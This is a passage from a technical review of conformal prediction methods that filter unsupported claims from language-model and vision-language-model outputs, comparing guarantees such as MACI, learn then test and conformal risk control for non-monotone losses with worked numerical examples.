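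$$K = \max\Big\{k : \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)} \ge \tau\Big\}$$

claims, where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. With τ = 0.9, the filter would keep all the claims in the shorter answer, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.904, but only five of the 20 in the longer one, since a sixth would bring the product down to 0.886.

If the scores were exact probabilities and the claims were independent, this product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. A threshold of 1 − α would then meet the target without calibration. Neither condition holds in practice, so MACI calibrates τ on labelled answers, as the basic filter does.

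With MACI, an answer's calibration value still depends on where its highest-scoring false claim ranks, but also on the scores of the claims above it. If 19 true claims and then a false one all score 0.98, the basic filter records 0.98, while MACI multiplies the 20 scores and records about 0.67. A confident error late in a long list therefore raises MACI's threshold much less than the basic filter's.

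The experiments may not have followed this rule exactly. Noh and colleagues' appendix describes code that multiplies the complements, $1-p$, starting from the least confident claim, which may select different claims. This difference doesn't affect the guarantee, provided that a stricter threshold never adds claims.

MACI scores each claim using three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, which each estimate the probability that the claim is true. It chooses the weights for combining these estimates and calibrates a threshold separately for each group of questions. One grouping of the medical questions separates requests for facts, for an interpretation of symptoms and for advice on what to do. Another uses a crude risk index that rises with the length of the answer and with words such as "always", and falls when the answer cites sources.

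The comparison on medical answers used 1,500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and was repeated 30 times. All the methods compared had fixed targets and came within a percentage point of them overall.

| Target | Claims kept by the basic filter | Claims kept by Cherian and colleagues' filter | Claims kept by MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

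The 2% in the table seems to conflict with the 24% that Cherian and colleagues report for frequency scores at the same target. This is probably because their 24% includes a threshold that depends on the question, whereas the basic filter in this table uses one threshold for all questions. If so, the flexible threshold saves more text on these answers than the learned score does.

Most of MACI's advantage comes from the multiplication and the separate calibration of each group, rather than from its extra models. When Noh and colleagues gave all three methods the same frequency scores and a 90% target, MACI kept 49%, 46% and 36% of the claims in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. With its three-model scores, it kept 52%, 46% and 41%. Judging from this test, Cherian and colleagues' filter appears to have used frequency scores throughout the comparison, without their learned combination.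 MACI's 50% is therefore better compared with the 39% they achieved with the learned score than with the 31% in the table, although the two experiments used different samples.

MACI's advantage was smaller on answers that human experts had labelled. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, the basic filter kept about 13% of claims whatever its target. MACI kept 45% at an 80% target, but only 15% at 90% and 10% at 95%. The 15% may be too low, since MACI kept 21% or 22% in each of three subject areas at the same target, but even at those rates it removed more than three quarters of the claims.

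### More even reliability with the same amount of text

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same target but aims to make reliability more even without a list of groups. A small neural network takes a numerical representation of the question and predicts how strict the threshold should be. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and compares the result with a single calibrated threshold. Because the network trains on separate data, the guarantee still holds on average if the network predicts badly, but reliability remains uneven.

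The test covered 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as landmarks, books and biographies, with labels from GPT-4o. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, the basic filter had a target of 80% but succeeded on only 65% of answers about artworks and on 88% of answers about movies. The adaptive filter brought these to 81% and 80%. Averaged over the eight categories, the distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points. However, the adaptive filter's results for individual categories varied more between random splits, because part of the data went to training the network.

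The adaptive filter kept only slightly more text than the basic filter on Gemma's answers (4.8 claims per answer against 4.6) and the same amount on Mistral 7B's (3.7). Both filters removed around four fifths of the true claims. The adaptive threshold mostly changed which categories lost claims, removing more from those where the basic filter had let too many errors through and fewer from the others.

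Rubashevskii and colleagues also tested Cherian and colleagues' learned scores, with thresholds that depended on the category. On Gemma's answers, this method removed more claims than the basic filter and exceeded the target success rate in all eight categories. Rubashevskii and colleagues suggest that enforcing a guarantee for every group can make thresholds too strict when there is little data. They had about 1,700 answers for training and calibration, while Cherian and colleagues had almost 3,800 for the medical experiment. The rise from 24% to 39% therefore shouldn't be taken as a typical gain from learning the score.

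Even with recent models, a strict target still removes most claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* reports results for its search agents with a 95% target. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the filter kept 11% to 43% of claims, and 17% to 60% of answers kept at least one claim. The 17% was for GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on real Google queries.

### Letting the stated probability vary

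The 63% for the shingles answer comes from a method that Cherian and colleagues call level-adaptive conformal prediction. It lowers the probability of correctness as far as needed to keep a target amount of text. For the medical questions, the target was at least 70% of the claims in most answers.

The method first predicts the level each question will need. Cherian and colleagues ran their fixed-level filter at 50 values of α on part of the data. For each question in another part, they recorded the smallest α at which the filter kept at least 70% of the claims and continued to do so at every larger value. They then fitted a function α(x) that predicts a value large enough for about 85% of questions with similar features, and restricted it to between 0.1 and 0.5. The stated probability, 1 − α(x), is therefore between 50% and 90%.

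A prediction of this kind is not yet a guarantee, so the filter calibrates its thresholds on fresh data, using each question's own α(x) in the penalty. The aim is for the stated probabilities to be calibrated in the same sense as a weather forecast. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days that receive one. For a range of stated probabilities $I$ and a group of questions $G$, the method guarantees that

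$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all correct} \mid 1-\alpha(X) \in I,\ X \in G) = \mathbb{E}[\,1-\alpha(X) \mid 1-\alpha(X) \in I,\ X \in G\,].$$

For the shingles answer, this means that among answers with stated probabilities between, say, 60% and 65%, the share with no unsupported claims should match the average stated probability. The chance that this particular answer is correct, given everything a doctor would know about shingles, may differ from 63%.

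The calibration has to include the ranges as features. Otherwise, only the average stated probability has to match the overall success rate. A filter could state 60% for half the questions and 90% for the other half, succeed on 75% of each, and still satisfy the guarantee, even though a reader couldn't use the stated probabilities to decide which answers to trust. Cherian and colleagues reproduced this failure in a simulation, where the stated and true probabilities were uncorrelated until they added the level itself as a feature.

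On the medical answers, the stated probabilities were mostly between 50% and 85% and closely matched the observed success rates. In every collection, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. Here, better scores raised the stated probabilities rather than the amount of text kept. A user can therefore use a better score to keep more text at the same probability, or to get a higher probability for the same text.

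In Noh and colleagues' sample of the same medical answers, 56% were free of unsupported claims when almost nothing had been removed, so a stated probability of 63% is only a little better than almost no filtering. The variation in this probability between answers is probably more useful, since readers can use it to distinguish an answer with an 85% chance of being fully supported from one with only a 50% chance.

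Noh and colleagues argue that a variable error level is unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed, low one. On biographies, they compared MACI, with a fixed 90% target, to the level-adaptive filter set to aim for the same retention. The level-adaptive filter kept 26% of the claims and 72% of its outputs were fully correct, while MACI kept 28% and 90% of its outputs were fully correct. The 72% could still be consistent with the filter's stated probabilities, because the filter used higher error levels by design. But MACI's result shows that keeping that much text didn't require a weaker promise. The same is true of the medical answers, where MACI kept 71% of claims on average with a fixed 80% target, about as much as Cherian and colleagues wanted to keep in most individual answers.

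A retention goal also lowers the stated probability most for the questions on which the model makes the most confident errors. A reader who ignores that probability will see answers of similar length whether it is 85% or 50%, whereas a fixed guarantee would shorten the unreliable ones. This results from the goal Cherian and colleagues chose, not from varying the probability itself. They point out that the same method could require a higher probability for high-stakes questions and accept a lower one elsewhere.

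### Allowing up to three false claims

Varying the probability didn't work well enough for biographies. The scores were less closely related to the truth than they had been for the medical answers. If the filter had to remove every false claim and still keep most of the text, it could rarely state a probability above 50%. Cherian and colleagues therefore changed the definition of success, so that a filtered biography could contain up to three false claims:

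$$\mathbb{P}(V \le 3) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

They combined this with a level that varied by question, and aimed to keep at least 80% of the claims.

The calibration is almost the same, except that each answer now contributes the score of its fourth-highest-scoring false claim instead of its highest. If the false claims in a biography score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, its value drops from 0.95 to 0.55. A biography with three or fewer false claims needs no filtering. As a result, up to three high-scoring false claims in one answer can no longer raise the threshold for every other answer.

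Mohri and Hashimoto's relaxed guarantee does less to prevent this because it limits the fraction of false claims rather than their number, so an answer with more true claims can also contain more false ones. The number of false claims is also a monotone loss, so the group guarantees and varying levels apply to it without a new proof.

The disadvantage is that the same limit allows a larger share of false claims in shorter answers. The biographies average about 27 claims, so three false ones would make up 11% of an average unfiltered biography but half of an answer cut to six claims. Cherian and colleagues suggest using the relaxed guarantee where errors do little harm or are hard to avoid, such as holiday recommendations or a list of approved drugs that might be worth testing against another disease. Even there, the limit is only meaningful alongside a minimum length, because a filter that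 always kept just the three highest-scoring claims, true or not, would satisfy it at any α.

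## Image descriptions with a certified limit on the share of false claims

In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) weight errors by severity, whereas a limit on the number of false claims counts a wrong colour and an invented person equally. Their filter, ConfLVLM, works on image descriptions written by vision-language models. *IntroConformal* (September 2026) follows ConfLVLM's experimental protocol but has a different guarantee. ConfLVLM limits the probability that an answer's total error is too large, while IntroConformal limits the expected fraction of kept claims that are false. Because that loss isn't monotone, IntroConformal needs a different kind of calibration.

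### Weighting errors by severity

For descriptions of everyday photographs, ConfLVLM adds 3 to an answer's loss when a claim invents or misidentifies an object, and 1 for any other kind of error, such as a wrong colour, position or count. If $W$ is the total over the kept claims and the user tolerates a total of $c$, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}(W \le c) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $c = 0$, this is the all-claims-correct guarantee. With $c = 2$, a description may contain two wrong colours but no invented objects. The loss is monotone because removing a claim never increases the total, so Li and colleagues can use the same split conformal calibration as Mohri and Hashimoto.

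The experiment used 500 photographs, 400 to calibrate the filter and 100 to test it, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, made at least one error in 88% of its unfiltered descriptions. The paper's abstract gives 88% as the share of claims that were false, but its other figures imply that only about a third were. At α = 10%, 10.2% of the filtered descriptions contained an error with no tolerance, and 21.2% did with a tolerance of 2.

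A tolerance can also make filtering unnecessary. About 49% of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions contained an error, but most of these errors were minor. With a tolerance of 2 and α = 30%, the filter removed nothing. The descriptions met the guarantee's terms on average, even though about half of them contained an error.

For chest X-ray reports, the penalty was 3 for a claim that contradicted the radiologist's report, 2 for an implausible addition to it and 1 for a plausible addition. Unfiltered reports from MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft, had a median total of 7. Raising the tolerated total from 0 to 3 at α = 10% cut the proportion of empty reports by more than half, but a total of 3 allows one contradiction of the radiologist's report.

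### Testing each threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) chooses a threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. Let $R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[F(\tau)]$ be the expected fraction of false claims at threshold τ. For each τ, the null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning $R(\tau) > \alpha$, and the method certifies the threshold only if the calibration answers provide strong enough evidence against that hypothesis.

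The evidence is the average fraction $\hat R(\tau)$ observed on the $n$ calibration answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by $x$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nx^2}$. If the threshold were unsafe, an observed average as low as $\hat R(\tau)$ would therefore have a probability of at most

$$p(\tau) = \exp\left\{-2n\left(\alpha - \hat R(\tau)\right)^2\right\} \quad \text{for } \hat R(\tau) < \alpha.$$

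This is a valid p-value. Certifying the threshold when $p(\tau) \le \delta$ is the same as requiring that an upper confidence bound on the true fraction be no higher than the target:

$$\hat R(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha.$$

Each test uses only the losses at its own threshold, so the fraction at neighbouring thresholds doesn't matter. The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for conformal risk control instead compares the chosen threshold with the one the method would have chosen if it had also used the new answer's labels. The chosen threshold is always at least as strict, and the proof needs monotonicity to conclude that its loss is no higher. Learn then test avoids this step, but it assumes that the answers are independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

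If τ̂ is the certified threshold, the result is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over calibration sets. Suppose that half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true false-claim fraction of 2%, and the other half to one with 18%. The expected fraction is 10%, so the filter has false-claim-rate control at 10%, but a user with one calibration set has an even chance of ending up at 18%. With α and δ both at 10%, learn then test rules this out, because at most a tenth of calibration sets may lead to a fraction above 10%.

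It doesn't limit the share of false claims under the unlucky tenth of thresholds. In the worst case, all the claims kept under those thresholds are false, and the expected share of false claims overall is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%. So neither guarantee implies the other at the same α.

*IntroConformal* uses the bounds from learn then test, which give a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the paper describes its method as conformal risk control and states its goal as a limit on an expectation.

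### What 400 images can certify

IntroConformal calibrates on 400 images with δ = 10%. Hoeffding's margin is then √(ln 10 / 800), or 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes the test for a 10% limit only if the observed false-claim fraction is at most 4.6%. For a monotone loss, conformal risk control would accept an observed average of up to 9.8% with the same number of images. Most of the difference comes from protecting against an unlucky calibration set.

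The margin depends on the number of images, not on how good the scores are. With fewer than 116 images, no threshold can pass a 10% test, even if the observed fraction is zero. This probably explains why the proportion of empty answers in *IntroConformal* fell sharply when the calibration set grew from 100 to 200 images. At a 5% target, even 400 images are too few to certify any threshold.

These figures are for a single threshold chosen in advance. IntroConformal tries every distinct score in the calibration set as a threshold, and there may be as many as 20,000 because it allows up to 50 claims per description. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing its test, and a filter that takes the lowest passing threshold is more likely to select one that passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by testing each of $m$ thresholds at level δ/m, which increases the margin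 to √(ln(m/δ) / 2n).

| Thresholds tested | Margin with 400 images | Highest observed fraction that passes at 10% | Level guaranteed if each test uses 10% without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 4.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.3 points | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.7 points | none | 15.4% |
| 20,000 | 12.4 points | none | 17.0% |

*IntroConformal* takes the approach in the last column. It tests each threshold at 10% and calculates that all the certified thresholds together meet a limit of 17%. The main results, which the charts label α = 0.1, therefore come with a guarantee that on average at least 83% of the kept claims in an answer are true. The paper discloses this and calls the setting a demonstration, not a recommendation for deployment. Its appendix gives a version of the algorithm that treats the user's α as the final limit. With 400 images and a 10% target, that version could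 not certify any threshold. It would need more than 600 images.

Counting the thresholds more carefully lowers the guaranteed level only from 17% to 16%, because the level depends on the logarithm of the number of thresholds. In one sample, LLaVA-1.5 made 788 claims about 100 images, which suggests about 3,200 thresholds for 400 images, not 20,000.

A sharper p-value would help more. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend one that combines a stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality with a bound due to Bentkus. It uses the fact that losses between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is close to zero. With 400 images, an observed fraction of about 7% would pass a single test at 10%, and about 3.5% would pass even after correction for 20,000 thresholds. A threshold with an observed fraction of 4.6% would have a guaranteed level of about 12% instead of 17%.

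### Testing from strict to lax

Fixed sequence testing avoids the correction for testing many thresholds. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, normally from strictest to laxest. The method tests each threshold in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. The filter uses the last threshold that passed.

Testing the thresholds in sequence needs no correction because the method stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The chance of certifying any unsafe threshold is therefore also at most δ, however many come later in the sequence.

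Testing thresholds in order, from strictest to laxest, suits the false-claim fraction well. At the strictest thresholds nearly every answer is empty and counts as error-free, so the early tests pass easily. The fraction then tends to rise as the filter keeps more text. The guarantee doesn't depend on a steady rise, but a temporary jump in the observed fraction can stop the testing before it reaches laxer thresholds that would have passed. IntroConformal avoids this problem because it takes the lowest threshold that passes. If the fraction rises smoothly, the two rules choose almost the same threshold, so testing in order would probably have given IntroConformal's filter a true 10% guarantee while removing little additional text.

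The candidate thresholds should also be fixed in advance, for example as a grid of 1,000 values. IntroConformal takes them from the calibration scores, which the theorem does not strictly cover. The effect should be tiny, since each candidate depends on only one of the 400 images.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed sequence testing with Bonferroni on a related task, in which a model lists the objects in a photograph. The false discovery rate here is the expected share of listed objects that aren't in the photograph. With 4,000 calibration images, about 1,000 thresholds and a target rate of 50%, the median list had six objects under fixed sequence testing and five under Bonferroni. The gain was small because the calibration set was large. By Hoeffding's formula, correcting for 1,000 thresholds adds 1.7 percentage points to the margin with 4,000 images, but 5.4 points with 400.

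### Asking the model to check its own claims

ConfLVLM's main score for photographs comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. *IntroConformal* argues that a filter can do better with signals from the model that wrote the description, and tests two such signals.

The first score, semantic stability, compares the model's internal representations of a claim at different depths. For each token, the method separately averages the representations in the last four layers and in the eight layers before them, then measures the angle between the two averages. The idea is that representations change more in the final layers when a claim has no basis in the image.

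The second, verification probability, comes from showing the model the image again with one claim and asking whether the statement is true. The method doesn't use the model's written answer, but the probabilities it gives to the words "Yes" and "No":

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of three baseball players. The false claim that each player was holding a bat scored 0.62, and a remark about camaraderie, which the labeller also counted as false, scored 0.88. The four true claims scored between 0.947 and 0.972. The threshold was 0.940, so the filter removed both false claims and kept all four true ones. In the description of a pizza picture, the same threshold removed a true claim about a wine glass, which scored 0.927.

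A common measure of such scores is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is no better than chance. Across nine combinations of task and model, this measure was 68% to 82% for verification probability, 51% to 66% for CLIP, and 49% to 58% for semantic stability. An alternative choice of layers for semantic stability did better in several settings, but on one task it gave false claims higher scores than true ones.

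### How much text the filter kept

The experiments tested five open vision-language models with 4 to 11 billion parameters on three kinds of image: the photographs from ConfLVLM, 516 pictures of different bird species, dog breeds and car models, and 500 scanned receipts. Each experiment used 400 images for calibration and the remaining 100 or 116 for testing. Language models supplied the truth labels. The table gives the results for verification probability and, for comparison, the proportion of empty answers under semantic stability.

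| Images and model | Average false-claim fraction | Empty answers | Empty answers, semantic stability | False claims removed | Removed claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4% | 25% | 64% | 97% | 59% |
| Photographs, Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.5% | 23% | 65% | 95% | 71% |
| Photographs, Llama-3.2-Vision | 3.7% | 13% | 73% | 94% | 82% |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL | 4.5% | 0% | 61% | 85% | 81% |
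| Photographs, Qwen3-VL | 3.6% | 0% | 43% | 79% | 88% |
| Birds, dogs and cars, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.3% | 78% | 91% | >99% | 60% |
| Birds, dogs and cars, Phi-3.5-Vision | 5.9% | 8% | 88% | 96% | 65% |
| Receipts, LLaVA-1.5 | 7.5% | 40% | 94% | 98% | 54% |
| Receipts, Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 53% | 87% | >99% | 75% |

Every measured fraction was below 10%, well below the guaranteed limit of 17%. Some were above the 4.6% that the filter required on the calibration images, which isn't surprising with so few test images.

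The better score left far fewer answers empty, but the filter still removed many true claims. The figures for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of the photographs imply that the filter kept roughly a fifth of all claims. The results for Qwen3-VL, the newest of the five models, imply that at most about 8% of its claims about the photographs were false before filtering, so it probably met a 10% target already. Because of its safety margin, the filter still brought the observed fraction of false claims below 4.6%. To do so, it removed roughly half of the model's claims, and nearly nine in ten of those were true.

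Verification probability's advantage held only partly for the pictures of birds, dogs and cars. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, it ranked claims better overall than CLIP did but left 78% of answers empty, compared with 61% for CLIP. A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee that few false claims get very high scores.

Small labelling errors also increased the share of empty answers, which rose from 25% to 54% when the researchers randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5 on photographs. The measured fraction of false claims fell to 1.2%, because the flipped labels made the calibration data look worse than they were.

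### Comparing filters that control different losses

*IntroConformal* reports that its filter left 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs empty, compared with 57% for ConfLVLM, but the two filters had different guarantees. The "risk" that the paper lists for ConfLVLM on three models (10.2%, 9.4% and 10.5%) is exactly the proportion of descriptions with any error that Li and colleagues report, while the figures for its own filter are average fractions of false claims. ConfLVLM was meeting an all-claims-correct target of 10%, which is much stricter than a 17% limit on the expected fraction of false claims, so some of its extra empty descriptions may be due to the stricter guarantee.

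Two other comparisons give better evidence that the score itself helps. Semantic stability, with the same calibration and target, left 64% of those descriptions empty. On the two Qwen models, which Li and colleagues didn't test, *IntroConformal* reports 42% and 30% empty answers with CLIP scores and none with verification probability. The CLIP risks it reports for these models are 3.9% and 6.3%. These are low for a filter calibrated to let 10% of answers contain an error, so they are probably false-claim fractions, and the comparison is probably fair.

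For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs, a limit on the share of false claims allowed little that an all-claims-correct guarantee would forbid. *IntroConformal* reports that 91% of the filtered descriptions contained no false claims, about the same as the 90% for ConfLVLM. If the other 9% contained an error and the average share of false claims across all descriptions was 5.4%, then on average about 60% of the kept claims in the descriptions with errors were false. That is possible only if those descriptions were very short or mostly wrong.

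## The same medical answers calibrated for the share of false claims

Cherian and colleagues calibrated their medical filter on 2,354 labelled answers. With that many answers and δ at 10%, learn then test with Hoeffding's bound needs a margin of 2.2 percentage points, so it can't certify any limit below 2.2% on the false-claim fraction, however good the scores are. Conformal risk control has a margin of about 0.04 points on the same answers, but it limits only the expected fraction and doesn't protect against an unlucky calibration set.

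The original proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover the false-claim fraction, because that fraction can rise when the threshold rises. Three papers from 2026 propose fixes, and Prinster and colleagues tested one of these fixes on Cherian and colleagues' medical answers.

### The calibration rule

Conformal risk control picks the least strict threshold at which the average loss would meet the target even if the new answer turned out as badly as possible. For $n$ calibration answers and a loss $L$ that never exceeds $B$, the rule is

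$$\hat\tau = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

If no threshold passes, the filter deletes everything. $B$ is 1 for both the false-claim fraction and the all-or-nothing indicator, so a threshold passes when the calibration losses add up to at most $\alpha(n+1) - 1$. With the indicator as the loss, this rule is the same as the split conformal calibration that Mohri and Hashimoto used.

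A small example shows how much the choice of loss matters. Suppose 19 calibration answers have five claims each, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Four answers have no false claims. The other 15 have one each, scored 0.9 in one answer, 0.8 in three, 0.7 in four, 0.6 in four and 0.5 in three. With α = 0.2, the losses may total at most 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3.

| Claims kept per answer | Answers with a false claim | Sum of false-claim fractions | Sum of monotonized fractions |
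|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.00 | 4.83 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.00 | 5.43 |

The all-claims-correct rule uses the second column. Keeping two claims per answer would leave four answers with an error, one more than the limit allows, so the rule keeps only the top claim in each.

Angelopoulos and colleagues begin the proof in *Conformal Risk Control* by supposing that the new answer has been labelled too. They then take the least strict threshold at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most α. This threshold depends on the collection of $n+1$ answers but not on their order. Under exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so its expected loss at that threshold is the average, which is at most α.

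The real rule uses $B$ in place of the new answer's unknown loss, which can only make the threshold stricter. If the loss is monotone, its expected value therefore stays at or below α, but a non-monotone loss could be higher at the stricter threshold.

For monotone losses, the rule keeps the expected loss close to the target $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$ when the answers are independent and the losses don't tend to jump at the same threshold. In one of their tests, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

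### How a bad threshold passes by luck

Without monotonicity, the rule can fail because it searches many thresholds and takes the least strict one that passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which every threshold but the strictest is equally bad. At each of these bad thresholds, an independent coin toss decides whether an answer's loss is 1 or 0. If the coin gives a loss of 1 with probability $p$, and a bad threshold passes the test with probability $q$, then with $m$ bad thresholds the expected loss on a new answer is

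$$p\left(1 - (1-q)^m\right).$$

With a fair coin, 19 calibration answers and a 20% target, a bad threshold passes if at most three of the 19 losses are 1, which has a probability of about 0.2%. With 100 bad thresholds, the expected loss is 10%, still within the target. With 1,000, it is 44%, close to the 50% a user would get by ignoring the calibration data. If the coin nearly always gives a loss of 1, enough thresholds can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

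More calibration data fixes this quickly. With 99 calibration answers instead of 19, the expected loss would stay below 0.1% even with a million fair-coin thresholds. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that the expected loss in this construction depends on the number of calibration answers relative to the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

Claim filters are also much less erratic than coin tosses. Moving the threshold past one score adds or removes a single claim in an answer, so the false-claim fractions at neighbouring thresholds are usually close. The search therefore has far fewer independent chances to succeed by luck than the number of thresholds suggests. This is a reason to expect violations to be small, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

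### Monotonized losses

The safest fix is to make the loss monotone by defining each answer's loss as its largest false-claim fraction at the current threshold or any stricter one. The original proof then applies, and the expected false-claim fraction is at most α with no extra term.

In the 19-answer example, if an answer's false claim scores 0.7, its fraction of false claims is 1/3 when the filter keeps three claims and 1/5 when it keeps all five. The monotonized loss stays at 1/3. The last column of the table lists the sums of this loss. With a limit of 3 on the sum, the filter can keep two claims per answer, one more than under the all-claims-correct rule, but the actual fractions at that threshold add up to only 2.

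Prinster and colleagues attribute the waste to Jensen's inequality, which here means that an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The average of maxima evaluates each answer at its own worst threshold, which differs between answers. The average curve is usually much smoother than the individual curves, so it makes more sense to take the maximum after averaging.

### Searching from the strict end

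Generalized conformal risk control, from *Conformal Policy Control*, does this. It starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it for as long as the average false-claim fraction, with the usual allowance for the new answer, stays at or below α. The chosen threshold is the lowest one for which it and every stricter threshold pass:

$$\hat\tau_+ = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{F_1(t) + \dots + F_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } t \ge \tau\right\}.$$

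The ordinary rule would accept a passing threshold even if some stricter threshold failed. The generalized one stops at the first failure.

In the example, the third column of the table never goes above 3, so the search reaches the bottom and the filter keeps all five claims. Fifteen of the 19 calibration answers (79%) contain a false claim, but each of those has only one false claim out of five, so the average fraction of false claims across all 19 answers is 3/19, or 15.8%.

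For the same scores, labels and α, the generalized search always keeps at least as much as the monotonized rule, which keeps at least as much as the all-claims-correct rule, as in this example. The monotonized fraction is never larger than the indicator, so a threshold that passes under the all-claims-correct rule also passes under the monotonized rule. The average fraction at any stricter threshold is never larger than the average monotonized fraction, so a threshold that passes under the monotonized rule also passes under the generalized search.

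Angelopoulos and colleagues described this way of choosing a threshold in an appendix in 2022 and proved that it meets the target in the limit of infinite calibration data. They didn't know whether it also does so with a finite set, and Prinster and colleagues show that it doesn't always. Their counterexample has three exchangeable losses, two for calibration and one for the new case, each with its maximum at a different threshold. Whichever loss is left out of the calibration, the search stops at the threshold where that loss is highest, and the expected loss is 1.5α.

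Those losses are artificial, but ordinary claims can produce the same effect. Suppose each of 100 answers has three claims, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All three claims are true in 62 answers, only the 0.8 claim is false in 17, and the 0.8 and 0.7 claims are false in 21. We draw one answer at random as the new one and use the other 99 for calibration. With α = 0.2, the calibration losses may total at most 19.

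- If the new answer is one of the 21 with two false claims, the calibration set is missing one of its worst members. The fractions at the lowest threshold add up to exactly 19, and the filter keeps all three claims. Two thirds of them are false.
- If the new answer is one of the 17 with one false claim, the sum at the lowest threshold is 19.33. The filter keeps two claims, and half of them are false.
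- If the new answer has no false claims, the filter keeps two claims, both true.

The expected false-claim fraction is (21 × 2/3 + 17 × 1/2)/100, or 22.5%. Always keeping two claims would give 19%, and always keeping three would give 19.7%. Either threshold is safe when used for every answer, but the filter is most lenient exactly when the new answer is one of the worst.

The example relies on drawing answers without replacement from a fixed pool, which exchangeability permits. If the answers were independent draws from a large population with these proportions, the calibration set would carry no information about the new answer, and choosing between two safe thresholds couldn't push the expected fraction above 20%. The risk with independent answers is that an unsafe threshold passes by luck.

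### Bounds based on stability

Prinster and colleagues bound the damage by measuring how much the threshold depends on any one answer. Suppose that swapping one calibration answer for another moves the threshold by at most ε on average, and that moving the threshold by some amount changes an answer's loss by at most $K$ times that amount. Then for exchangeable answers

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau_+)] \le \alpha + K\varepsilon.$$

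The theorem also requires that the loss be bounded and never exceed α at the strictest threshold. A threshold that deletes every claim meets the second condition. If $K$ is known, the user can estimate ε from the calibration data, lower the target accordingly, and get a guarantee at the original α.

In the 19-answer example, the threshold is very sensitive to individual answers. If one of the four clean answers had a false claim scoring 0.8, the fractions would add up to 3 with three claims kept and 3.25 with four, so the search would stop at three claims instead of five. With thousands of answers, a single one has much less influence.

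The condition on $K$ is a bigger problem. The false-claim fraction stays constant while the threshold is between scores and jumps when the threshold passes a score. An arbitrarily small change in the threshold can therefore change the fraction by a large amount, so no finite $K$ exists. This means the theorem doesn't cover the loss in the medical experiment, even though Prinster and colleagues present that loss as a natural test of the method. A smoothed filter, which removed claims near the threshold with gradually changing probability, might satisfy the condition, but the guarantee would apply only to that smoothed filter.

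*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) avoids this difficulty in its main theorem by measuring stability in the loss itself. The theorem compares two average losses over the same $n+1$ answers. The first uses each answer's loss at a threshold calibrated on the other $n$ answers. The second uses every answer's loss at a reference threshold calibrated on all $n+1$. The method is β-stable if, in expectation, the first average exceeds the second by at most β. If the method is β-stable and the reference threshold keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, the real filter keeps it at or below α.

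For the pool of 100 answers, the leave-one-out average is 22.5%. A reference rule that uses the whole pool would keep three claims, and the average fraction of false claims would be 19.7%, so β is 2.8 points. For monotone losses, β is zero and the theorem reduces to the original guarantee.

The remaining work is to find β without knowing the labels of future answers. For any loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos gives a bound for independent answers and a fixed grid of thresholds, provided the strictest has zero loss. If the grid divides the range into $m$ equal steps, the excess over α is at most

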